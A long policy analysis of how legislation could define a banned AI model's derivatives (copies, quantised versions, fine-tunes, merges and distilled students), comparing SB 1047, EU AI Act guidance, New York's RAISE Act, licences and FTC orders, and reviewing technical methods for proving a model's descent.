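The widest reading still misses every model in cases 6 to 9, and it bans many models that nobody fears, such as a translation tool from M's developer. If the ban named L's developer instead, it would cover every fine-tune of L, which could be a very large number if L were popular. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models on Hugging Face. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is headquartered in China, so it probably qualifies as a covered company. If the secretary issued guidance against Alibaba's AI, whether contractors could use any of those derivatives would depend on the meaning of "developed by".

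Section 6604 of the same act sets a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. It orders standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. An application is the product built around a model, so an agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, using another company's software, could argue that it had no DeepSeek application to remove. But the wording does not require the successor to come from DeepSeek, so it could cover the same application under a new owner and a new name.

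### When the developer's name disappears

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published their investigation of Chinese models in American companies on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, the chairmen warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. Their three examples are the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

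Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, presented Composer 2 as its own model but had built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Under a ban on AI "developed by" Moonshot, a Cursor customer could have broken the law while believing the model was American.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving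 costs. Replacing one of them could take up to six months, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer, so an enforcer looking for invoices or payments to a banned company would find nothing. The useful evidence is in download records, engineers' notes and the model's weights, and the company under investigation controls the first two.

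The same uncertainty about origin affects companies that are open about their models. Thomson Reuters told reporters at its news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. That might make Thomson Reuters the developer under a rule that counts only the last company to train a model, but Alibaba, which made Qwen, would still be a developer under a rule that counts every company that trained it.

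The chairmen want Congress to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would list the components of an AI product, and a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from the bill of materials if Anysphere had filled it in honestly.

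The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials would still have to define a Chinese model, and Anysphere and Thomson Reuters could both claim that their models no longer counted as Chinese.

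The software industry objected mainly to restrictions on the models themselves, in July, before news of the disclosure plan. More than 270 organisations signed a letter, which Microsoft hosts, against premature limits on open-weight AI. They argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Founders of nearly 200 start-ups wrote separately to President Trump, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a ban on downloads. They argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading but would make American start-ups less competitive, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 in *致信总统表达立场* (2026), citing Politico.

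The founders are right that an American ban would not remove copies held abroad, but it could stop a defence contractor from using a copy if the contractor knew which model it had. Their objection about competitiveness is weaker against a disclosure rule, which would let a start-up keep using its model. But the start-up would have to trace the model's origins, which might be known only to a supplier that had renamed it.

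## Defining a banned model by inherited weights

Anysphere gave its coding model a new name, but the weights still came partly from Moonshot's training. A law can apply regardless of a model's name by banning any model whose weights were computed from those of Model M, or from those of another model that descends from M.

The definition should cover a model only if M's weights themselves were a starting point or an ingredient in making it. This excludes a student model trained on M's answers, although that model depends indirectly on the weights that produced those answers.

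Under this definition, the ban covers the exact copy, the 4-bit copy, the medical fine-tune and the merged model (cases 1 to 4). It also covers a larger model built from M's weights through model expansion, a technique that Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of training compute. It misses the adapter in case 5, which contains only changes to be applied to M, and everything in cases 6 to 9. A more difficult question is whether a descendant of M becomes a different model once it has changed enough. Several legal texts draw such a line, though none does so for a ban.

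### The four derivatives in California's bill

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required safety protocols and audits from developers of "covered models". These were mainly models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill also applied to a "covered model derivative", which meant any of four things:

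1. an unmodified copy of a covered model
2. a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning"
3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
4. a copy combined with other software.

Training M took only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, counting L's training, so M would not have been a covered model. But a ban could use the same four clauses with M in place of the covered model. The exact copy would then fall under the first clause. The 4-bit copy would fall under the second, because rounding uses no data and so isn't fine-tuning, which the bill defines as adjusting weights by exposing the model to additional data.

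The third clause should cover the medical fine-tune, but read literally it doesn't, because the hospital's training cost at most $560,000 and the clause excludes any fine-tune that costs less than $10 million. At Denain and Wu's rates, $10 million buys between 1.8 × 10^24 and 8.3 × 10^24 operations. The drafters can hardly have wanted to exclude cheaper fine-tunes, since removing a model's safeguards may cost only a few thousand dollars. They may have carried the price condition over from the definition of a covered model, where it exempts small projects.

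A prosecutor could instead rely on the fourth clause, because the hospital will connect the model to its billing software. But nobody can run a model without other software. If connecting a model to any other software is enough, the fourth clause covers every working copy and the limits in the third clause have no effect. A defendant would ask the court to resolve this ambiguity in the defendant's favour, as criminal courts often do.

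The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), filed in January, copies most of this language, but its second clause covers modifications "related to fine-tuning", where California has "unrelated". The change looks like a mistake because it makes the third clause redundant. In a ban, this wording would prohibit the hospital's tool. It would also exclude the 4-bit copy from the second clause, so the prosecutor would have to argue that a rounded copy is "unmodified" or rely on the clause about other software.

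### Europe's one-third rule

The European Commission (2025) faced the same problem in its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Act places duties on a model's "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the market. If the original provider keeps working on a model after the main training run, the Commission regards every later version as the same model. If somebody else modifies it, they become the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

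The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of new data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model above 10^25 has systemic risk, which covers M but not L, because L is exactly at 10^25. On compute alone, the fallback threshold would therefore be about 3.3 × 10^24 for someone modifying M and 3.3 × 10^22 for someone modifying L.

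Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower ratio, but its purpose is to decide when fine-tuning should count towards a US reporting threshold. They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original compute, and they rounded that share up to 15%. The table applies all three cut-offs to M at the same rates as before.

| Cut-off | Operations needed to cross it from M | Cost of crossing it | Does the medical fine-tune cross it? | Did M cross it, starting from L? |
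|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | $36 million to $168 million | No | No |
| EU guidelines, one third | 4 × 10^24 | $4.8 million to $22.4 million | No | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 1.8 × 10^24 | $2.2 million to $10.1 million | No | Yes |

The hospital used 10^23 operations, less than 1% of M's total, so its harmless tool stays banned under all three cut-offs. The last column shows a harder problem for a legislator. M's developer added only a fifth to L's compute, so under the European one-third threshold M still counts as the same model as L. A ban that applied this threshold consistently could not separate the prohibited model from its lawful parent.

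An earlier version of the European rule would have treated them differently. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes a second trigger in the consultation draft, under which a modifier also became a provider if the combined compute passed 10^25 for the first time. M's developer met this condition, but the final guidelines on modifiers omit it.

### When a line for duties decides what is contraband

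These rules determine who must document, test and report on a model, and a company remains responsible whether or not a modification exceeds the limits. Under SB 1047, a copy fine-tuned beyond the limits became a separate covered model with a new developer. The European Commission likewise presumes that a heavily modified version of a systemic-risk model still has high-impact capabilities.

Under a ban on M alone, by contrast, a model past the same line is no longer M, so anyone may own it. Someone who wants M's ability can therefore get it legally by paying for more training. That training need not achieve anything, because every operation counts, even if M is fed text that it already predicts well and its weights barely change. Crossing the one-third line this way costs about twice as much as training M again from L, so it would mainly tempt people who lack M's recipe.

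The high European threshold also has little to do with whether two models are the same. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that so many different people modify models that regulating them all directly could be impractical and stifle innovation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold means that most fine-tuning brings no provider duties. The Commission adds that its guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A regulator can work with a rule of thumb like this, but people who could go to prison for breaking a ban need to know in advance whether it covers a particular file.

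SB 1047's $10 million price condition would be especially unfair in a criminal law. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^24 operations costs between $6 million and $28 million, depending on the price of renting chips and how efficiently they run. Two people could therefore hold identical files, only one of which cost more than $10 million to make.

Hacker, who studies law, and Holweg, who studies operations management, consider a compute threshold insufficient alone. Even light fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and removing its safety training takes little computing. They would add "consequence scanning", a structured check for new dangers. Under their proposal, a modification is substantial if it crosses the one-third compute threshold or if the scan finds a major risk, and otherwise it is insubstantial. A third category, the entirely new model, covers cases such as a different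 architecture, very different behaviour or distillation.

This is a sensible way to assign duties, but it would give the wrong results as a test of whether a model is still M. A change that made M more dangerous would be substantial, so the result could escape the ban as a different model. The medical fine-tune, which made M less dangerous, would be insubstantial and remain banned. A drafter could keep the scan but reverse its effect, so that only a change that removes the prohibited ability would exempt a model from the ban.

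### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another approach is to compare what the two models do, regardless of how much training took place. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two such measures. They set no thresholds and state that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

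Their preferred measure scores both models on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

*D* = Σ |*Mᵢ* − *Xᵢ*|,

where *Mᵢ* is M's score on ability *i* and *Xᵢ* is the altered model's. Suppose M scores 6 on all four. The medical fine-tune drops to 2 on the ability that long tasks depend on and stays at 6 on the rest, so *D* is 4. Another developer improves M by 1.5 on every ability, so *D* is 6. With a cut-off of 5, the harmless tool would still be M and the stronger model would be a new one.

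Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single difference. This would reverse that result, since the largest differences are 4 and 1.5, but it would still treat a rise of 4 in the dangerous ability the same as a fall of 4. A ban needs a measure that distinguishes a rise from a fall in the ability that the legislator fears.

The second measure, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take from work that Goel and colleagues published in 2025, compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities that each model gives to the options:

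*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8 and every question has four options. Two independent models would then have an expected agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.9, *κ* is about 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. *κ* reveals differences between models with equal scores, but it depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

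Neither measure can establish descent, because the model in case 9, built by a team that never heard of M, could have exactly M's scores and a *D* of zero. Behaviour is more useful for deciding whether a model that descends from M should stay banned.

### How much of M a merged model contains

The merged model in case 4, which is 30% M, works out as *L* + 0.3*m* + 0.7*f*, where *m* is M's change to L and *f* is the change in F, the lawful fine-tune that supplied the rest. Take a single weight that is 1.00 in L, 1.10 in M and 0.98 in F. In the merged model it becomes

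(0.3 × 1.10) + (0.7 × 0.98) = 0.33 + 0.686 = 1.016.

M supplied 0.33 of that number, or about a third. But 0.30 of the 0.33 was already in L, so only 0.03 comes from the training that made M different from L. That is 30% of the 0.10 change the training made.

A law could ban any merge with more than, say, 25% M, but this percentage is a poor measure of M's influence. Suppose a merge is 30% M and 70% F. If M's changes to L are typically five times as large as F's, M accounts for 1.5 parts of the movement away from L and F for 0.7, which makes M's share 68%. If F's changes are five times as large, M's share is 8%. The proportions can also vary within the model. Someone could take 24 of 80 layers from M and the other 56 from F, and the merge would still be 30% M but would contain some of M's layers unchanged.

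Dilution is also reversible. Averaging M with L leaves half of *m*, and averaging the result with L three more times leaves a sixteenth, or 6.25%. Anyone with a copy of L can subtract it, multiply the remainder by 16 and add L back, which restores M apart from magnified rounding errors. A file with 6% of M's change can therefore be converted back into M, while one with 30% may have lost the dangerous ability. A legislator might choose a percentage for convenience, but no percentage separates dangerous files from safe ones.

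A better solution could be to ban every merge that used M's weights, exempting those that lack the prohibited ability. SB 1047 works in a similar way. One exception refers to "other software, including other models", which implies that a model counts as software, so a merge with any proportion of M would arguably be a derivative under the fourth clause. Whether M's part in the merge mattered would be a separate question, because the same exception excludes harm that the covered model did not materially help to make possible.

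### Whether descent should ever lapse

A rule of permanent descent is easy to state. Any model descended from M stays banned, however it is later changed, and courts don't have to hear arguments about test scores. The rule also guards against abilities that are hidden rather than gone. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. The hospital's tool might therefore fail at long tasks only because its last round of training taught it to do something else, and a little more training might bring the ability back. If a low score could lift the ban, an evader could suppress the ability for the test and restore it afterwards.

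However, the legislator banned M for what it can do, and the hospital's tool can't do it. A ban that applied permanently to M's descendants would also keep spreading. The IBM model that Laufer and colleagues traced had 146 recorded descendants, and each merge with a model from another family would carry the ban into that family. Eventually the ban would cover models with an imperceptible trace of M, because one distant ancestor used it.

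The ban also assumes that training can change a model's legal status, since L is lawful but M, made by training L with a fifth more computing, is prohibited. It would be odd to insist that no amount of training could make a prohibited model lawful. The experiments on fine-tuning raise a further problem, because M is a fine-tune of L. If fine-tuning seldom creates or removes abilities, many of M's abilities may already have been present in L, which anyone can download.

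A model should be able to stop counting as a descendant of M, but a low score should not be enough. A tester should also try to restore the ability with a modest amount of further training. The natural benchmark for that amount is the 2 × 10^24 operations it took to turn L into M. If the hospital's model needs about as many to regain M's ability, a wrongdoer gains nothing by starting from it rather than L, and there is little reason to treat it more harshly than L. If 10^22 operations are enough, at a cost of $12,000 to $56,000, it is still M for practical purposes. The tester must use well under 2 × 10^24 operations, or L would fail the test as well.

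The European Commission already has a procedure that a ban could adapt. A provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the compute threshold, but the provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Adding safeguards to a capable model doesn't exempt it. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Under a criminal ban, the hospital would also need legal protection while it submitted the model for testing, because applying for release would otherwise mean admitting to possession.

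### Models that share a parent

In case 8, another team made a model by applying M's published recipe to L, M's parent. Because the two models share a parent, a test for similar weights will show that they are closely related. It will also show that M is closely related to every lawful fine-tune of L.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose L's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. M and F were each made by changing those weights by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the hospital then changed M's weights by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The table gives correlations with M's weights, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

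| Model compared with M | Correlation of the weights | Correlation of the changes from L |
|---|---|---|
| F, a lawful fine-tune of L | 0.9975 | 0 |
| Case 4, the merged model | 0.9988 | 0.39 |
| Case 3, the medical fine-tune | 0.99995 | 0.98 |
| Case 8, the same recipe applied to L | 0.9975 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The middle column is nearly useless as evidence because L accounts for almost all of the similarity. Subtracting L first, as in the last column, separates the lawful fine-tune from M's descendants. In practice, fine-tunes of L may share some changes, for instance because their developers used similar data, so an examiner should not expect the remaining similarity to be exactly zero.

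Even then, Case 8 remains a problem. The more closely the second team follows the recipe, the more its changes will resemble M's. At a correlation of 0.39, its model would look like the merge. If the team used the same data in the same order, with the same settings and chips, it could in principle produce M's exact weights. A ban on M's file would cover that model, but a ban on M's descendants would not, even though nobody could tell the two files apart.

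The statute should therefore ban models "derived from M" rather than models "related to M", and the prosecutor should have to rule out a shared parent model. A legislator who also wants to ban the second team's model needs a definition based on the model's training recipe or abilities.

### What proof of descent would look like

The best evidence would usually be the maker's own records, such as a download log, a training script that loads M's weights, or a settings file that lists the models combined in a merge. Public records are much weaker. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record details such as derivation for 2,875 popular models, because Hugging Face's own data often lacked them. A model card naming M as the base would be useful evidence against the person who wrote it, but a missing card proves nothing. Regulation does little to improve these records. The European duty to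 document modifications applies only above the one-third line, so it would not require the hospital to keep a record. Even regulated medical products have poor records. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration omitted technical details needed to evaluate changes to a model.

Even without records, an examiner can sometimes reproduce the suspect file. If F is public, the examiner can average it with M in the suspected proportions and compare the result with the merged model, weight by weight. A match across all 70 billion weights, apart from rounding, would leave little doubt that the merged model was made from M. The examiner can also reproduce a 4-bit copy if it was made with a known program. The hospital's fine-tune is harder to reproduce without the hospital's data. But if even one of its large matrices matches M's and differs from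 L's, the model is very unlikely to have been trained separately, unless someone repeated M's training almost exactly.

If the maker altered every matrix and kept no records, the prosecutor has to rely on statistics. The bit-distance test that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 was right 93.5% of the time, but it sorts models into families, and M, L and the second team's model all belong to the same one. A court would need to know how often a test wrongly identifies M as the ancestor of a model that came from L by another route. An examiner could measure this by making many fine-tunes and merges from L, some through M and some not, and running the test without knowing which were which. The sample should include several models trained on M's own recipe, since the test is most likely to mistake those for descendants of M and so incriminate an innocent developer. The error rate would apply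 only to the kinds of alteration in the sample, so a defendant who had used a different method could fairly object.

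## Defining a banned model by training on its outputs

A comparison of weights cannot identify case 6, the smaller model trained on a million of M's answers. That student has 8 billion weights and M has 70 billion, so an examiner has nothing to line up. Even a student of M's exact size would not inherit its numbers. The developer takes a prompt *x* and M's answer *y*, and adjusts the student's own weights to reduce

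loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of M's answer, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. M's text appears in this formula but its weights do not, and the developer may never have had access to them.

A definition can therefore treat the student as a descendant only if it extends to M's outputs. New York enacted such a definition and soon repealed it. A family of model licences and a proposal in copyright law contain others, and the US Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete models include wording that could be adapted.

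### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulated "frontier models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The original text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, also included any student model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the distillation clause extended this ban to those student models.

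The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". If a ban on M used this wording, it would not cover a student as large as M, however much the student had learned from M. It probably would not cover a student trained by reinforcement learning with M scoring its attempts either, because engineers don't usually call that supervised learning. The parties could also dispute whether a student is "similar" if it matches M on long tasks but knows far less about everything else.

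The price floor would exempt most students. It counted only the cost of computing for the final training run, which is less than $300 in case 6. At Denain and Wu's rates, $5 million buys between 9 × 10^23 and 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a range that includes the 2 × 10^24 it took to turn L into M. The floor suited a law aimed at companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, but in a ban on possession it would exempt the copies that the most people can afford to make.

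The clause might also have covered an innocent developer, because it did not require intent to copy. A prosecutor could argue that case 7, the model trained on a web crawl, used "the output of a larger model" if it was smaller than M, similarly capable and cost more than $5 million. The developer's best defence would be that predicting web text is self-supervised learning, a distinction few legislators are likely to have had in mind.

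Counsel Stack gives the distillation clause's effective date as 19 March 2026. Hochul signed an amended Act without the clause eight days later, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definition of a frontier model is copied almost word for word from California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the compute total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student model is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training would not count towards the student's total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses nearly the same wording and has no distillation clause either.

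### How much computing a student saves

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two other ways to bring students within laws based on training compute. One is to regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, however little computing the student's training took. This rule would apply even if the developer kept the teacher secret and released only the student. The other is to lower the threshold for reused models in proportion to the computing that reuse saves, which they put at up to about tenfold. At tenfold, a threshold of 10^26 operations would become 10^25 for a student.

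The evidence for the tenfold figure comes from experiments that measured different things.

| Method | Example | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | MiniLLM | 60% less compute for the same performance, or 2.5 times |
| Distillation | Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| Distillation | TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| Distillation | MiniMA | 50 times less compute |
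| Kickstarting, where a trained agent guides a new one | Agents with several expert teachers | 9.58 times fewer training steps |
| Reincarnation, where reinforcement learning reuses earlier agents | Matching the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times less compute |
| Reincarnation | Surpassing the earlier agent | 2 to 5 times less compute |

A model 7.5 times smaller does not necessarily take 7.5 times less computing to train, and it may not perform as well as its teacher. The MiniLLM comparison is the most useful for language models because it holds performance constant, and it shows a much smaller saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings. Tenfold is a reasonable allowance for a regulator who wants to miss few students, but a poor estimate of the typical saving.

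Lowering the threshold would not help with case 6. Training M took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of which is 1.2 × 10^24. Training the student on M's answers took about 4.8 × 10^19. Even if the student's base model had first been trained on 10 trillion tokens of other text, the total would be only 4.8 × 10^23. Regulating every student of M would cover case 6, but it would also cover a model that had learned nothing from M except how to format dates.

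### Purpose, dependence or any use at all

The OpenRAIL licences, which let people use a model freely except for certain harmful purposes, rely on the developer's aim to define a derivative model. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion counts another model as a derivative if someone made it by transferring patterns from the original's weights or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly to the Model". It expressly includes training on synthetic data that the original generated, and it sets no minimum cost, size or number of outputs. This wording covers case 6 and excludes case 7, whose developer did not aim to imitate M.

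A licence is a weak way to enforce such a definition. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so its developer may have nothing to license. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to restrict. A statutory ban could borrow OpenRAIL's wording without depending on contract law. They also warn that restrictions on outputs can obstruct research and competition, although a ban on imitating one dangerous model would obstruct them less than the terms that every major developer now imposes.

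*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that if a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, it should presume that any model "principally derived" from that model's outputs or distilled weights is tainted too. The later model's developer could rebut this presumption by proving an independent, lawful lineage or by rebuilding the model to remove the taint. The idea comes from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule, under which American courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search.

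"Principally derived" means that one model materially depends on another. A court could look at the share of training data that came from the earlier model, or at whether that data gave the later model a core capability. In case 6 these two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If the student's base model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, the billion tokens in M's million answers would be about 0.01% of the total. But they are all of the final training data, and may account for all the student's ability at long tasks. A tester could check this by giving the same tasks to the student and to its base model, if the base model is available.

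Mukherjee and Chang put the burden of proof on developers because developers control the records. That is fair to a company that trained the model, but someone who only downloaded it has no training records to produce. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must also prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Shifting the burden would fit a licensing scheme or a civil order better than a ban that carries prison sentences.

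The Federal Trade Commission's orders use the broadest wording. In a 2021 settlement, the Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The company had used their photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. The Commission included similar requirements in a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in a 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. These cases concerned people's data, but a legislator could easily write "in whole or in part using M's outputs".

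The phrase worked against Everalbum because the order bound one company, which could check how it had used its own photos. In a general ban, the same phrase would cover any model whose training data contained a single sentence by M.

The table shows how each wording applies to models that have none of M's weights. In each wording, M replaces the model or data that the original text protects.

| Object | RAISE clause | OpenRAIL | "Principally derived" | "In whole or in part" |
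|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 6, trained on M's answers | No, too cheap | Yes | Yes, if M supplied a core ability | Yes |
| A student of case 6's model | No | Unclear | Yes, if the dependence continues | Probably |
| Case 7, trained on a web crawl | Arguably, if large and capable enough | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Case 8, M's recipe applied to L | No | No | No | No |
| Case 9, an unrelated model | No | No | No | No |

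The entries for case 8 assume that M's recipe contains no text written by M. Developers often use a model's own answers as training data for its next version. If M's developer did this and published the data, a team that followed the recipe exactly would train on M's outputs, perhaps without realising it.

### How many answers are enough

If the law separated students from bystanders by the amount of M's text they used, a limit low enough to cover deliberate imitation would also cover accidental use. The developers of StepGap needed only 1,000 labelled examples to pass on most of a narrow skill, and a web crawl can contain far more of M's text than that. Suppose the developer in case 7 collects 10 trillion tokens and M wrote one in every thousand. The model then trains on 10 billion tokens from M, ten times as many as the student in case 6.

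The million answers in case 6 could all show M completing long tasks, while the pages in case 7 might be product reviews and travel guides, so a model would learn different things from each set. How the answers were selected therefore matters more than how many there are, and is better evidence of what the developer wanted.

If a statute banned every model trained on any of M's outputs, nearly every new general-purpose model could become illegal once M's writing had spread across the web. Web pages rarely state which model wrote them, so developers cannot reliably filter out M's text. The statute could exempt models trained only on text collected before M's release, since they cannot have learned from M's outputs. This exemption would be simple to apply where dated records exist, but fewer new models would qualify each year.

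Later generations of students raise a similar problem. Suppose each model in a chain starting from M gets half its final training data from the model before it and the rest from people. M's direct or indirect share is 50% for the first student, 25% for the second and 12.5% for the third. A rule with a 20% threshold would exempt the third student even if it could still do everything the legislator feared. A rule based only on whether each model depends on the previous one would cover every later model in the chain, however small M's share became.

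The RAISE clause covered only students of the large models, so it would have missed a model trained on a student's outputs. A ban on M with the same gap would be easy to evade, because a developer could train a disposable student for a few hundred dollars and then train the model it wanted on that student's answers. Mukherjee and Chang designed their test to prevent this kind of evasion.

The best definition for a ban would cover a model if it has the prohibited ability and its developer used M's answers, directly or through other models, to teach it that ability. This includes later generations of models deliberately trained this way, but not a descendant that no longer has the ability. It also excludes case 7 and a model that learned only to format dates. It covers case 6 only if a million answers were enough to pass on M's ability at long tasks, and earlier experiments with harder problems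 suggest that this is far from certain. The drawback is that an enforcer must prove both that the model has the ability and where the ability came from.

### Detecting a student's teacher

The simplest proof that a student model was trained on M's outputs is a copy of M's answers in its training data, along with a script that uses them. Without the developer's records, an investigator has to infer from the student itself which model's outputs it was trained on.

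*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests for distillation by comparing the student with the base model it started from. A resemblance to the banned model may be evidence of distillation if it appeared during further training, but not if the base model already had it. The method works without the original training prompts, which an investigator is unlikely to have. However, it needs the base model, which a developer who is hiding the teacher may also hide.

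The researchers struggled to find clean examples for testing their method because most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. They mainly paired teachers and students from different American companies, where legal constraints make earlier distillation less likely. A court should be cautious about applying accuracy figures from these pairs to a model with a more complicated distillation history.

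If the investigator has only text, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) can compare the student's answers with those of several possible teachers. It first measures how much the possible teachers differ on each prompt, because almost any two models will give similar answers to a simple factual question. According to the paper, an earlier method that matches grammatical patterns has no built-in way to reject every candidate, so it can name a teacher even when the real one is not on the list.

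*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a way to detect distillation that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would help an investigator who has seized a file and cannot obtain M. The method can also pick the most likely teacher from a list. The method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), tested on students of DeepSeek's reasoning models, identified the true teacher "to some extent". Tracing is harder when a student has several teachers, and in that case the method could only partly measure one teacher's contribution.

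Like tests for inherited weights, all these methods risk confusing M with a similar model. Students of the model in case 8 may look like M's students. If M learned from an older model, other students of that model may resemble M. An examiner should therefore include such models among the candidates.

Developers can make detection easier by marking a model's answers in advance. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers had two marked teachers each write 40,000 passages and trained a student on each set. A test for the mark detected it in 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. At those rates, an examiner checking 20 texts would expect about 16 detections from a marked teacher's student and usually none from an unmarked teacher's student. The passages contained about 20 million tokens, a fiftieth of the text in case 6. But the experiment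 does not show how often the test would flag a model whose training data merely included some marked web pages, because the control students had learned from unmarked models.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the teacher's words to make a student trained on them as easy as possible to detect. The method gave stronger detection than earlier fingerprints, with little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when the researchers did not know the student's architecture. But anyone running M's weights on their own computer could skip this step. The mark in *WoE Wrote It?* is harder to avoid because its designers built it to survive theft of the weights.

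A mark in a model's answers cannot help show that another model was trained on them if people collected the answers before the developer added the mark. A government that wants this evidence would have to require developers to mark answers before it knows which models it will ban.

Someone who downloads a student has even less evidence of its origin. Its file matches no published hash, and its model card need not mention M. Comparing its text with M's would require samples of M's answers, but a large public archive of these could be used to train more students. An authority could instead publish a few hundred answers on harmless subjects. Those might be enough to raise suspicion that the model was trained on M's outputs, but probably not to prove it.

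### The American accusations and China's reply

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, in which they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

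Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Fable 5 is one of the two models that Lutnick restricted by name in June. If that order had been a lasting ban that also covered models trained on the restricted models' outputs, Kimi K3 could have been illegal too, even though it has a different name, developer and weights. Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States by September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

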